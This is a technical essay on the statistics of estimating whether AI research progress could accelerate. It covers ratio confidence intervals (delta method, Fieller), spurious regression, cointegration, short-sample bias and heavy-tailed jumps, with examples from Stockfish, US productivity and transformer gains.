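With g at 0.8 and s at 0.2, the average estimate of r is about 6% too high. With s at 0.45, the formula gives 32%, but the next term in the expansion would add another 30%, so the approximation no longer works. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average does not exist. As Franz notes, denominators very close to zero produce such extreme ratios that averaging more of them does not help. The formula describes the average if we exclude such denominators.

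The skew matters less for a single estimate than for an average of several. Measured input growth is as likely to be too low as too high, so about half of all estimates still fall below the true r. But if research input grows at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 in three successive years while efficiency grows at 1.0 in each, the yearly ratios average 1.53, whereas dividing average efficiency growth by average input growth gives 1.25. Franz calls averaging the separate ratios the index method, and warns that its confidence intervals can contain the true ratio much less often than they should.

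### The delta method and Fieller's interval

The most common interval for a ratio comes from the delta method, which treats the errors as small. The proportional error in r is then the proportional error in g_A minus the proportional error in g_I. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of r is

s_r = r sqrt(s_A^2/g_A^2 + s_I^2/g_I^2)

If efficiency growth is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and input growth is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, the standard error of r is 1.25 × sqrt(0.09 + 0.0625), or 0.49, and its 95% interval is 0.29 to 2.21. The assumed values are realistic. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the language model halving time corresponds to a standard error of about 0.27 in efficiency growth. The 95% interval for input growth is 1.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, close to the spread of published staff growth figures for AI companies.

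This interval is symmetric, although the errors in a ratio are not. The statistician E. C. Fieller developed a method that avoids the division, and set it out in a 1954 paper. It tests each possible value of r in turn. If a value is correct, g_A - r g_I is truly zero, and its measured value has a variance of s_A^2 + r^2 s_I^2. The Fieller interval contains every r for which the measured value is close enough to zero:

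(g_A - r g_I)^2 <= z^2 (s_A^2 + r^2 s_I^2)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. In the example, this becomes

0.486 r^2 - 1.6 r + 0.654 <= 0

The solutions of the quadratic equation, 0.48 and 2.81, are the limits of the Fieller interval. Both are higher than the delta method's limits, and the upper limit is much further from 1.25 than the lower one.

Short series widen the interval further, because the standard errors are themselves uncertain. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that Fieller's method gives exactly the intended confidence for normally distributed data if z comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty. With four yearly pairs of growth rates and the same standard errors, z rises to 3.18 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 6.8. With three pairs, about as many as AI companies' records could supply, z is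 4.30 and the set contains every positive value of r.

Cunningham and colleagues use an r of exactly 1. If the two growth rates behind it had standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2, Fieller's 95% interval for r would be 0.44 to 1.85. The rise in research productivity that their model requires for acceleration would then be between 8% and 35% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead of 15%. They estimate the actual rise at 9%, which is inside that range, so we couldn't tell from their estimate whether AI had reached the threshold.

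### What an unbounded set means

If the standard error of input growth is 0.45 instead of 0.2, the 95% interval for input growth runs from -0.08 to 1.68, which includes zero. The coefficient of r^2 in Fieller's inequality, g_I^2 - z^2 s_I^2, changes from positive to negative. The inequality then holds outside the two roots of the quadratic instead of between them, so the 95% set for r is everything below -12 or above 0.40. The delta method gives an interval from -0.31 to 2.81, which rules out an r of 4 even though the data are compatible with it.

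The set includes negative values because research input might have shrunk slightly while efficiency grew. Under the Jones law with balanced growth and a positive lambda, this requires a negative beta, which means ideas are getting easier to find. As beta falls towards zero, r rises without limit, and once beta is negative, r is negative too. The negative values of r and the very large positive ones therefore both describe accelerating progress. The inverse, 1/r, equals beta/lambda and passes smoothly through zero, so its 95% set is an ordinary interval from -0.08 to 2.5. If other evidence shows that research input grew, a researcher can drop the negative values and conclude that r is above 0.40, with no upper limit.

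Von Luxburg and Franz explain the method with a graph that has input growth on the horizontal axis and efficiency growth on the vertical axis. The estimate of r is the slope of the line from the origin to the measured point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the confidence set contains the slope of every line through the origin that touches the ellipse.

- If the ellipse does not reach the vertical axis, the slopes have a lowest and a highest value.
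- If it crosses the vertical axis, one of the lines is vertical, so the slopes have no upper limit.
- If it contains the origin, every line touches it, and the data rule out no value of r.

With a standard error of 0.45 for input growth, the ellipse would contain the origin if the standard error of efficiency growth were above 1.2. That is not far-fetched, since the pooled 90% interval for language models, 2 to 22 months, corresponds to a standard error of about 1.15 when converted to growth rates.

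The 95% confidence set for the ratio is bounded only if estimated input growth is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For computer vision, where the number of authors grew at about 0.64 a year, the standard error must be below about 0.33. For SAT solvers, where the number of authors grew at only 0.08 a year, it must be below about 0.04. The high estimate of r for SAT solvers therefore depends on measuring a very small growth rate accurately.

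A method for computing confidence intervals for a ratio must sometimes produce an unbounded set if it is to be reliable in every case. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables*, proved that for certain problems, including estimating ratios of regression coefficients, no interval can have both a positive confidence level and a finite expected length. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended the result to a wider class of economic models.

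For example, suppose efficiency grows at 1.0 a year and research input at only 0.02, so that r is 50. With a standard error of 0.2, a researcher could easily measure input growth as 0.2. The estimate of r would then be 5, and the delta interval would run from about -5 to 15, far below the true value. If true input growth were 0.002, r would be 500, yet the data would look almost the same. Any method that always gives finite limits will miss the true value almost every time in some such case. Dufour shows that neither corrected standard errors nor bootstrapping, which repeats the estimate on many resamples of the data, solves the problem if the intervals are always finite. More data does not remove the worst case either, because the minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size, as Hwang and Liu (1992) point out in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence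 regions*.

These theorems concern the worst case, and Franz finds that the delta method works very well when the denominator is far from zero relative to its error. For example, the chess program studied by Erdil and colleagues has a beta of 0.476 with a standard error of 0.066, so beta is about seven standard errors from zero. Their standard error of 0.15 for r gives a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12. Fieller's method gives 0.54 to 1.15, using the correlation between the two exponents implied by the reported standard errors.

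Tsao (1998) found it unjustifiable to publish a ratio only when its interval is finite, because the confidence level among the finite intervals can fall to zero in the worst case. Suppose that 95 of 100 confidence sets contain the true value, and that 60 of the 100 are unbounded and cover every possible value. All 60 unbounded sets are correct, so only 35 of the 40 finite ones are, or 88%. A collection of estimates of r that left out fields with unbounded sets would therefore be less reliable than its stated confidence level.

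### US productivity and an infinite standard error

Even a long series can leave a ratio imprecisely estimated. Erdil and colleagues fitted the Jones law to 66 yearly observations of US productivity between 1948 and 2014. They estimated lambda at 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and beta at 5.42, with a standard error of 2.51. Lambda divided by beta gives an r of 0.245, close to the growth-rate ratio of 0.27.

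They then refitted the model to 100 resamples of the data. The standard error of r across the resamples was 17.4, about 70 times the estimate of r. This figure is unreliable because the true standard error is infinite. The estimates of lambda and beta roughly follow bell curves, so a few resamples with a beta near zero can largely determine the computed standard error, and another 100 resamples could give a very different figure.

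The two exponents are hard to estimate because productivity and research input rose together. The logarithms of the two series have a correlation of 0.974. If lambda and beta are both high, the extra benefit from more researchers offsets the greater difficulty of finding ideas, so the fit is almost as good as when both are low. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the effective sample size when estimating the exponents separately:

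effective sample size = n (1 - rho^2)

Here rho is the correlation between the two series. With 67 yearly values and a correlation of 0.974, the effective sample size is about 3, and the standard errors of lambda and beta are about 4.4 times as large as they would be if the series were uncorrelated. Balanced growth is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1. AI efficiency and research input have both grown fast, so the same problem is likely to arise once researchers have enough data to fit the Jones law to them.

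The correlation affects the estimate of r much less, because lambda and beta rise and fall together and their ratio stays near 0.25 in most resamples. The ratio becomes unstable only when both exponents are close to zero. Lambda was negative in 6 of the 100 resamples, and Erdil and colleagues identified these as the source of the instability. When they kept only the resamples with a positive lambda, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error fell from 17.4 to 0.056.

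### Whether to require a positive lambda

A negative lambda would mean that adding researchers slows progress. Erdil and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it is reasonable to assume that lambda is not negative. But discarding the resamples in which lambda came out negative removes the results that conflict most with that assumption, which makes the data look more informative than they are.

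The data do not rule out a lambda of zero (p = 0.13), and r is zero whenever lambda is zero. Yet an interval of two standard errors around the published estimate of 0.251 runs from about 0.14 to 0.36, which excludes zero. The lower limit of 0.14 therefore comes from discarding resamples and has little support in the data.

A better approach is to calculate the full confidence set and then remove the values that the assumption rules out. If the assumption is correct, this never removes the true value, so the confidence level does not fall. For US productivity, Fieller's 95% set runs from about -0.5 to 0.31, assuming that the errors in the two exponents have the same correlation of 0.974 as the series. Requiring lambda and beta to be positive leaves 0 to 0.31, which still allows for research input having had almost no effect. Researchers can also build the assumption into a Bayesian prior,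 which at least makes its influence explicit.

The 95% confidence set is only just bounded, because the estimate of beta is 2.2 standard errors from zero. The 99% set would be unbounded.

The standard error of 0.056 also leaves out uncertainty about how to measure research input. Bloom and his co-authors, who compiled the data, originally estimated beta at about 3.1 with lambda fixed at 1, which gives an r of 0.32. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports results for two other ways of adjusting research spending for wages. These lowered beta to 2.5 and 2.6, raising r to 0.40 and 0.38, each a change larger than the standard error.

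### Testing r = 1 without dividing

To find out whether progress would accelerate, it is enough to know whether r is above or below 1. When research input is growing, r is 1 exactly when g_A equals g_I, so a researcher can test whether the difference between the growth rates is zero:

z = (g_A - g_I) / sqrt(s_A^2 + s_I^2)

In the first example, the difference is 0.2 and its standard error is 0.36, which gives a z of 0.55 and a p-value of 0.58, so the data are compatible with an r of 1. When the standard error of input growth rises to 0.45, the p-value is 0.71. The test still works, even though the confidence set for r has become unbounded.

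The Fieller set contains 1 exactly when this test does not reject r = 1 at the same confidence level. The delta-method interval can include 1 when the test rejects r = 1, or exclude 1 when the test does not, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Efficiency growth (standard error) | Input growth (standard error) | r | Delta interval | Fieller set | p-value for r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
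| 1.0 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.2) | 1.25 | 0.29 to 2.21 | 0.48 to 2.81 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 (0.3) | 0.8 (0.45) | 1.25 | -0.31 to 2.81 | Above 0.40 or below -12 | 0.71 |
| 1.0 (0.1) | 0.5 (0.2) | 2.00 | 0.38 to 3.62 | 1.07 to 9.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 (0.1) | 1.0 (0.3) | 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 1.27 | 0.11 |

The delta interval includes 1 in the third row, although the data favor acceleration, and excludes 1 in the fourth, although the data do not rule out acceleration. The delta method therefore tends to understate the evidence for a high r and overstate the evidence for a low one.

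The same approach works for other thresholds. In Ho and Whitfill's model, where research also needs computation, the threshold is 3, so the researcher would test whether g_A equals 3 g_I. With the growth rates in the first row, the p-value is 0.04, so those data would count against acceleration under that model.

Avoiding the division does not make the data more precise. With the standard errors in the first row and input growth measured at 0.8, the test would reject an r of 1 only if measured efficiency growth were above about 4.5-fold a year or below 1.1-fold. Most published central estimates for AI fall between those limits.

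When researchers can estimate the exponents, they can test whether lambda equals beta. The difference lambda - beta also remains meaningful if beta is zero or negative. For the chess program, the difference is -0.08 with a standard error of about 0.07, so the data do not establish whether r is above or below 1. For US productivity, it is -4.1 with a standard error of about 1.7, again assuming a correlation of 0.974. The p-value is 0.02, which is fairly strong evidence that lambda is smaller than beta, even though the bootstrap standard error of their ratio is infinite.

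## Regression on short series that both trend upward

US productivity and research input have a correlation of 0.974, which makes lambda and beta hard to separate. This correlation is much weaker evidence that research drives productivity than it looks, because two unrelated series that both rise over time can be just as closely correlated. Econometricians call an apparently strong link between such series a spurious regression.

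The statistician Udny Yule published an early example of spurious correlation in 1926. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària (2011) recount in *A Simple Test for Spurious Regressions* that the share of marriages held in the Church of England had a correlation of more than 95% with the death rate between 1866 and 1911. The economist David Hendry later found a similarly close fit between British consumer prices and cumulative rainfall.

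### How often unrelated series look related

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. Each series had 50 values. They regressed one series in each pair on the other and applied the usual significance test, which should give a false positive 5% of the time. It gave one about three quarters of the time.

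The test failed because the usual formula underestimated the standard error of the slope by a factor of 5.6. Researchers normally treat a slope as significant if it is about 2 standard errors from zero. For these random walks, Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold should have been 11.2 standard errors.

Adding more unrelated series to the regression made false links even more common. In the table, R-squared is the share of the variation in one series that the regression accounts for, adjusted for the number of explanatory series.

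| Unrelated explanatory series | False links | Average R-squared | False links using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

The last column shows the same test applied to the changes between consecutive values. In a random walk these changes are independent, so the test works roughly as it should.

A longer series makes the problem worse. Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that the test statistic grows without limit as unrelated random walks get longer, so the usual test eventually shows a link every time. R-squared does not shrink to zero as the series get longer, according to *HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend* (2019). If both series also drift upward, the test statistic grows in proportion to their length, so twenty years of data would produce a statistic about twice as large as ten years would.

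Real data can behave the same way. Granger and Newbold cite a regression of UK consumption on spending and the money supply for 1947–1962, a period about as long as the AI record. The adjusted R-squared was 0.99 for the levels of the series and -0.03 for their yearly changes. In an example from Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series*, US income per person accounts for 94% of the variation in attendance at American League baseball games, but yearly changes in income account for only 0.5% of the variation in yearly changes in attendance.

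### AI efficiency and author counts

The danger is greater for AI than in these examples because AI efficiency and author numbers have grown so quickly that their trends are much larger than any other variation in the data. Suppose efficiency grows at 1.04 a year, as in language models, and author numbers grow at 0.64, as in computer vision. Suppose also that each year efficiency is typically about 30% above or below its trend, author numbers are about 15% above or below theirs, and these deviations are unrelated. A regression on 12 yearly points would still have an R-squared of about 0.99.

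Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària prove that when two unrelated random walks both drift upward, the slope from regressing one on the other approaches the ratio of their average growth rates. With average growth rates of 1.04 and 0.64, the slope would be about 1.6. Researchers use this same ratio to estimate r, so a close fit between the two series is no evidence that the Jones law holds or that growth is balanced.

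Any other growing series that stayed equally close to its trend would fit about as well. A series that grew by 20% a year would give an r of 5.7, whatever it counted. A researcher would need a reason from outside the regression to prefer author counts to this series.

In US data, the estimated trend in research productivity has depended on which growing inputs were counted. Bloom and his co-authors measured research input by the number of researchers and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added research capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers. From 1968 to 2019, research capital grew by 3.4% a year and patent applications by 3.2%, while the number of researchers grew by only 2.1%. After allowing for both inputs, they found no long-run fall in research productivity and concluded that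 research capital had been scarce. They also measured output by patents instead of productivity, which made a decline less likely to appear. The similar growth rates of capital and patents are weak evidence on their own, for the same reason that a close fit between efficiency and author numbers is.

Douglas and Verstyuk compared six measures of AI output with a combination of computing equipment and labor. Their R-squared values ranged from 0.66 to 0.93, with 9 to 26 observations per measure. They set the weight on computation at 0.2, using payroll data and economic theory, so they could not adjust it to improve the fit. This was sensible, but another smooth series with a similar growth rate could have produced similar R-squared values. They acknowledge that even several decades of yearly data are a small sample.

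Granger and Newbold recommended analyzing changes as well as levels, but much of the useful information about r is in the trends. Under perfectly balanced growth, the yearly changes in both logarithms are constant, so a regression on changes would have no variation from which to estimate r.

Data on individual projects could provide variation that does not come from a shared trend. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on the computation and performance of 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated the skills of the researchers behind each one. Comparing projects from the same year can show how computation and skill affect results, but not whether ideas get harder to find over time.

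### How much information yearly data contain

Yearly values also contain less information than their number suggests, because a series that is above its trend one year is usually above it the next. This is serial correlation. If rho is the correlation between one year's deviation and the next, the correlation over two years is often close to rho^2, over three years rho^3, and so on. For n values with variance s^2, the variance of their average is then roughly

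(s^2/n)(1 + 2 rho + 2 rho^2 + ...) = (s^2/n)(1 + rho)/(1 - rho)

Independent values would have a variance of s^2/n, so the effective sample size is

n(1 - rho)/(1 + rho)

With 12 yearly points and a rho of 0.7, the effective sample size is 12 × 0.3/1.7, or about 2. Rho here is the correlation between successive values of one series, not between two different series as in the earlier rule for US productivity.

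The formula assumes a long series. For the average of only 12 points, the exact figure is 2.7. For a growth rate estimated by fitting a line, the 12 points are worth about 4.8 independent ones, so the standard error is about 1.6 times what it would be if the errors were independent. If a researcher ignored serial correlation and reported an r of 1.3 with an interval from 1.1 to 1.5, the correct interval would be about 0.98 to 1.62, even if efficiency growth were the only source of error.

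More frequent readings do not help. With monthly data over the same 12 years, n rises to 144, but rho rises to 0.97, and the formula still gives about 2.

A similar formula explains why unrelated series so often look related. Granger and Newbold quote a result from the statistician Maurice Kendall for two unrelated series whose successive values have correlations of rho_1 and rho_2. The variance of the correlation between the series is about

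(1/n)(1 + rho_1 rho_2)/(1 - rho_1 rho_2)

With 20 points and both correlations at 0.9, the expected R-squared is 0.47, compared with about 0.05 for independent values.

### Cointegration

The standard defense against spurious regression is to test for cointegration. Two drifting series are cointegrated if some combination of them does not drift. A person and a dog on a leash may both wander a long way, but the leash limits the distance between them.

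The Jones law predicts such a relationship. Taking logarithms and solving for ln A gives

ln A = r ln I + (ln theta - ln g_A)/beta

If the growth rate of efficiency varies around a constant level, the last term does not drift, so neither does ln A - r ln I. Efficiency and research input are then cointegrated, and r is the coefficient that links them. If they are instead unrelated random walks, every combination of them drifts.

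Fixed trends need more care because two unrelated series that each follow a straight line with some noise can always be combined so that the lines cancel. Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària therefore remove a straight line from each series before testing whether the remainders are linked. With 25 observations, their 5% threshold is equivalent to an ordinary test statistic of 4.6. Under their test, the link between marriages and deaths in Yule's data is not significant.

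Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, applied cointegration analysis to yearly US data from 1948 to 1997 on patent applications, the stock of patents, the number of scientists and engineers, and productivity. Their method, developed by Søren Johansen, estimates how many stable long-run relationships exist among a group of series. It also allows research input to respond to progress as well as cause it.

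The study found two relationships. In the first, new patents depend on the number of researchers and the existing stock of patents. A 1% larger stock leads to at least 1% more new patents, so past discoveries do not slow the growth of the stock (beta is zero or negative in the Jones law). In the second, doubling the stock of patents raises productivity by only 10%.

The result for beta conflicts with the 5.42 that Erdil and colleagues estimated from US productivity over an overlapping period. The weak link between patents and productivity does not explain the conflict by itself, because if productivity were a fixed power of the patent stock, switching measures would change the size of beta but not its sign. Abdih and Joutz suggest that new knowledge has been slow to spread through the economy. Patent counts may also be misleading, since Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law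 can affect them. Even with 50 years of data and a method designed for trending series, the sign of beta depends on how researchers measure progress.

A yearly efficiency series for language models from 2012 to 2023 would have only 12 points, while Noriega and Ventosa-Santaulària's table of thresholds starts at 25. Growiec and colleagues rejected an official series on research capital because it began in 1999, which they considered too recent to show long-run patterns.

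By a rough calculation, 12 yearly points are too few to detect cointegration reliably. Suppose that efficiency and research input are cointegrated, and that half of any gap between efficiency and its long-run relationship with research input closes each year. With 12 points, the standard error of the estimated closing rate is about 0.25, so the test statistic would typically be between 2 and 3. The 5% threshold for a common cointegration test is about 3.9 at this length, so the test would usually miss the relationship. Detecting it even half the time would take around 30 yearly points, and more if the gap closed more slowly.

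Johansen's method needs even more data when there are several series. With four series and two past values of each, every equation has nine coefficients, including a constant. Twelve years of annual data would leave only ten usable observations for estimating them.

### Why short series exaggerate diminishing returns

Even when the link between effort and progress is real, estimates of beta from a short series tend to be too high, because beta determines how quickly efficiency returns to its growth path after a shock.

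Suppose efficiency would grow at a constant rate g on its balanced growth path, and let d be the gap between the logarithm of actual efficiency and that path. If research input stays on course, the Jones law gives

g_A = g e^(-beta d)

For a small gap, this is approximately g(1 - beta d). Efficiency that is above its path therefore grows more slowly than g, and the gap shrinks by about beta g d a year. Adding a random yearly shock e gives

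d_next = phi d + e, where phi = 1 - beta g

Phi is the persistence, the share of a gap that remains a year later. The speed of return is 1 - phi, which equals beta g. If g is 1.0 a year, close to the estimate for language models, the speed of return equals beta.

Estimates of phi from short series are too low on average. The researcher has to estimate the normal level of the series from the same few points, and that estimate lies closer to the data than the true level does. The series therefore appears to return to normal more often than it really does. Le Breton and Pham credit Leonid Hurwicz, Maurice Kendall and several others with calculating the size of this bias. For T observations, it is approximately

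bias in phi = -(1 + 3 phi)/T

With phi at 0.5 and T at 10, the bias is -0.25. The average estimate of phi is then 0.25, and the speed of return appears to be 0.75 instead of 0.5. This overstates beta by 50%. If lambda is unchanged, the estimate of r is a third too low, so a true r of 1.2 would appear as 0.8.

If the researcher also estimates a straight-line trend, the bias is about -(2 + 4 phi)/T. The table shows both cases for a true r of 1.2 and a true phi of 0.5.

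| Yearly observations | Apparent r, trend known | Apparent r, trend estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

These figures assume that efficiency stays close to its growth path, that yearly shocks are independent and equally variable, and that measurement is exact. The formula is an approximation and is less reliable when T is small or phi is close to 1. The bias can reverse if shocks are not independent. Ng (2017) finds that the estimated speed of return can be too low instead of too high for some processes whose shocks are correlated over long periods. Random errors in measured efficiency, by contrast, usually raise the estimate of beta further.

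The most important assumption for r is that lambda stays the same. This holds if the researcher fixes lambda in advance, as Bloom and his co-authors did by setting it at 1. If the researcher estimates both exponents and the long-run relationship between the series determines their ratio, lambda rises along with beta and r changes little, but both exponents are still too large. With r at 1.2, overstating both by half would also overstate the difference between them by half, making an acceleration look faster than it would be.

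A longer period reduces the bias, but dividing the same ten years into quarters does not. With 40 quarterly readings, phi is 0.875 and the formula gives a speed of return of 0.86 a year, slightly worse than the 0.75 from yearly data. *Bias in the Estimation of the Mean Reversion Parameter in Continuous Time* (Yu, 2012) studies this problem for series that change continuously.

A researcher can correct the estimate by solving the formula for phi:

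corrected phi = (T phi-hat + 1)/(T - 3)

With ten data points, the correction raises an estimate of 0.25 to 0.5, but it also raises the standard error from about 0.27 to 0.39. The correction removes most of the bias, but beta remains highly uncertain.

The same bias makes it harder to judge how much information a series contains. If the true serial correlation is 0.7, the average estimate from 12 points is only about 0.44. Using that figure, a researcher would calculate an effective sample size of 4.7 instead of 2.1.

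### Testing whether research input matters

Erdil and colleagues test whether a measure of research input helps explain progress by fitting the Jones law twice, once with lambda free to vary and once with lambda fixed at zero. When lambda is zero, effort has no effect, and progress depends only on how much has already happened. They then use a likelihood ratio test to check whether allowing effort to matter improves the fit by more than chance would.

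The number of US researchers fails this test against productivity (p = 0.13). A rougher check, based on the share of resamples with a negative lambda, gives a p-value of about 0.06, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research input affects productivity at all. They think this strengthens the case of critics such as Alexey Guzey, who objected to the input measures that Bloom and his co-authors used.

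The failure to detect an effect is also only weak evidence that effort does not matter. The estimate of lambda for US productivity has a standard error of 0.82, so even if the true value were 1, the test would detect an effect only about a quarter of the time.

The chess program passes (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues also fitted the versions with and without effort to the first 80% of the chess data and compared their predictions for the rest. The version with effort gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high. They call this only a slight advantage and warn that additional controls or a different model could overturn the result.

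Passing the test shows that a measure helps predict progress, but another series with similar movements might pass too. The test offers some protection against spurious regression because research input must explain changes in the growth rate, so a shared upward trend in efficiency and input is not enough to pass.

Researchers cannot run the test on AI fields with a single measured growth rate. For computer vision and reinforcement learning, Erdil and colleagues chose priors that allowed only positive values of lambda, so they assumed that research effort matters when they calculated the intervals for r in those fields.

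That assumption is reasonable without a statistical test, because algorithms would not improve if nobody designed new training methods, ran experiments or wrote the code. Erdil and colleagues accept that there may be good reasons of this kind to believe effort matters, but insist that the US productivity data are not among them. Granger and Newbold similarly argued that when a regression has a very high R-squared, the researcher has to rely on the underlying theory. They also complained that economic theories are usually vague about how long a cause takes to have an effect.

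The theory gives good reason to think that lambda is positive, but it does not specify whether to count authors, staff or computation, or how many years to allow between the research and the gain in efficiency. It also gives little information about the size of lambda, which for a given beta determines whether progress would fade or accelerate.

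## Rare large improvements and the effective sample size

An average growth rate predicts future growth poorly if one or two discoveries produced most of the past growth. Suppose the logarithm of efficiency rises by 0.5 in each of nine years and by 5.5 in the tenth because of a new design. The average is 1.0 a year, so r is 0.91 if research input grows threefold a year. A researcher whose data stopped after the ninth year would have measured growth of 0.5 a year and an r of 0.46. Both averages are accurate for their periods, but more than half of the ten-year total comes from one event, and ten years of data provide little evidence about how often such events happen.

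### Heavy tails and the error of an average

A distribution has heavy tails when rare, very large values account for much of the total. In a bell curve, values more than six standard deviations above the average are over a million times rarer than values more than three standard deviations above it. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a large value x falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to x^(-alpha). If alpha is 1.5, values above 2x are only about 2.8 times rarer than values above x.

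Erdil and colleagues model such data with stable distributions. The sum of independent draws from a stable distribution has the same distribution as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The index alpha sets how heavy the tails are, and three other parameters set the location, spread and skew. When alpha is 2, the distribution is normal. When alpha is below 2, the variance is infinite, and when it is 1 or below, there is no finite mean to estimate.

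The value of alpha determines how quickly more data improves an average. If each draw has a spread of c, the sum of n independent draws has a spread of c n^(1/alpha). Dividing by n gives

error of the mean = c n^(-(1 - 1/alpha))

Halving this error takes 2^(alpha/(alpha - 1)) times as much data. The last column of the table shows how many bell-curve observations with the same spread c would give an equally precise average.

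| alpha | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error | 12 observations are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | n^(-0.50) | 4 times | 12 |
| 1.8 | n^(-0.44) | 4.8 times | 9.1 |
| 1.5 | n^(-0.33) | 8 times | 5.2 |
| 1.2 | n^(-0.17) | 64 times | 2.3 |

This loss is separate from the loss due to serial correlation, and a series can suffer from both.

The same rule applies to a stable process, a random path whose changes over any interval follow a stable distribution. Its steady drift grows in proportion to time, while its random spread grows as time to the power 1/alpha. As with serial correlation, only a longer record makes an average growth rate more precise. If alpha is 1.5, halving the error of a ten-year average would take an 80-year record.

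Heavy tails also make typical estimates too low if all the large shocks are upward. In a stable process of this kind with an alpha of 1.5, growth is below its long-run average in two thirds of periods, however long the periods are. Most short records would therefore give an r that is too low, and a few would give one that is far too high.

### The Stockfish chess engine

Erdil and colleagues used a stable process to study Stockfish, the open-source chess program behind their most detailed software estimate. Stockfish's developers publish the strength of successive versions in Elo points, the standard rating scale for chess, and a formula for how much strength extra computation adds. The researchers used the formula to convert a gain of E points into an efficiency gain of e^(E/143), so about 99 points correspond to a doubling of efficiency. This gave 255 efficiency observations between 2013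 and 2024, which they compared with daily test counts, their measure of research input.

Efficiency mostly made small movements around a rising trend, but it jumped in 2020, when the developers began to evaluate board positions with a small neural network. Under a model with bell-curve noise, a jump this large is almost impossible, and Erdil and colleagues warn that fitting such a model to these data can bias the estimated exponents. They instead chose a stable process in which all jumps are upward.

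In their model, the random process of progress runs faster when research input, I, is higher. Let S be the total of I^lambda over a period. The expected rise in A^beta is proportional to S, and its random spread is proportional to S^(1/alpha) at a given level of efficiency. More tests therefore increase both expected progress and the number of chances for a jump.

The fitted exponents, 0.392 for lambda and 0.476 for beta, give an r of 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. The growth-rate ratio, 0.55/0.23, is 2.4.

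Most of the gap probably arises because growth was not balanced. With the fitted exponents and input growth of 0.23, balanced growth in efficiency would be only 0.825 × 0.23, or 0.19 a year. If the Jones law held without noise, growth would have to fall from about 1.6 a year to 0.3 over the ten years to average 0.55. The rapid early gains count as a lasting return on effort in the ratio, whereas in the fitted model they came from ideas that were easier to find. Erdil and colleagues also show that the ratio works best when lambda is large, and lambda is small here.

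The 2020 jump also raises the ratio, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A jump of 100 Elo points, for example, would add about 0.07 to average yearly growth over ten years, and removing it would lower the ratio from 2.4 to 2.1. The jump would have to exceed 500 points to explain the whole gap.

The researchers chose to fit their model to the first 80% of the data so that the fitting data would include the jump. With an earlier cutoff, the fitted alpha was close to 2, so years of data had shown little sign of heavy tails. The comparison between the versions with and without research effort would then have depended mainly on which had the slightly lower alpha, and so gave the jump a higher probability.

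This was a reasonable choice for testing whether effort matters, but it meant the test could not show whether the model would have predicted a jump. The evidence for heavy tails also comes largely from one event. Even the fitted stable process rarely produced jumps like the one in 2020 in the researchers' simulations.

The standard error of 0.15 may therefore be too small. It comes from 100 bootstrap fits, and an ordinary bootstrap leaves out any given observation about 37% of the time and can never include a jump larger than those in the data. Erdil and colleagues also found that different assumptions about the noise changed their estimates substantially. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish result more weight than its estimates for other software fields because the data are better, and describes it as weak evidence against accelerating progress. That reading is fair, but it is based on 255 observations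 of one program, which contain only one change of this size.

### How much of AI progress came from the transformer

The transformer may have been a similar jump for language models. Ho and colleagues estimated its effect by adding a term to their scaling law that lets transformers have a lower loss than other designs of the same size, date and amount of training text. They fitted the law to 103 transformers and 127 other models. They found that the transformer lowered the loss by 4.6%, as much as using 7.2 times the computation (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). At the average pace they estimated, a 7.2-fold gain is almost two years of progress, or about 20% of the total gain they measured, on a log scale.

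Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a much larger share by running experiments. They removed individual improvements from a small modern transformer, such as its optimizer or its way of encoding word positions. Most of these improvements saved less than half of the computation. But the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, and they extrapolated it to 77-fold at the amount of computation typical in 2017.

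For 2023 levels of computation, their extrapolation gives a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012:

| Source of the gain | Size | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row refers to the "Chinchilla" scaling law of 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential trend suggests.

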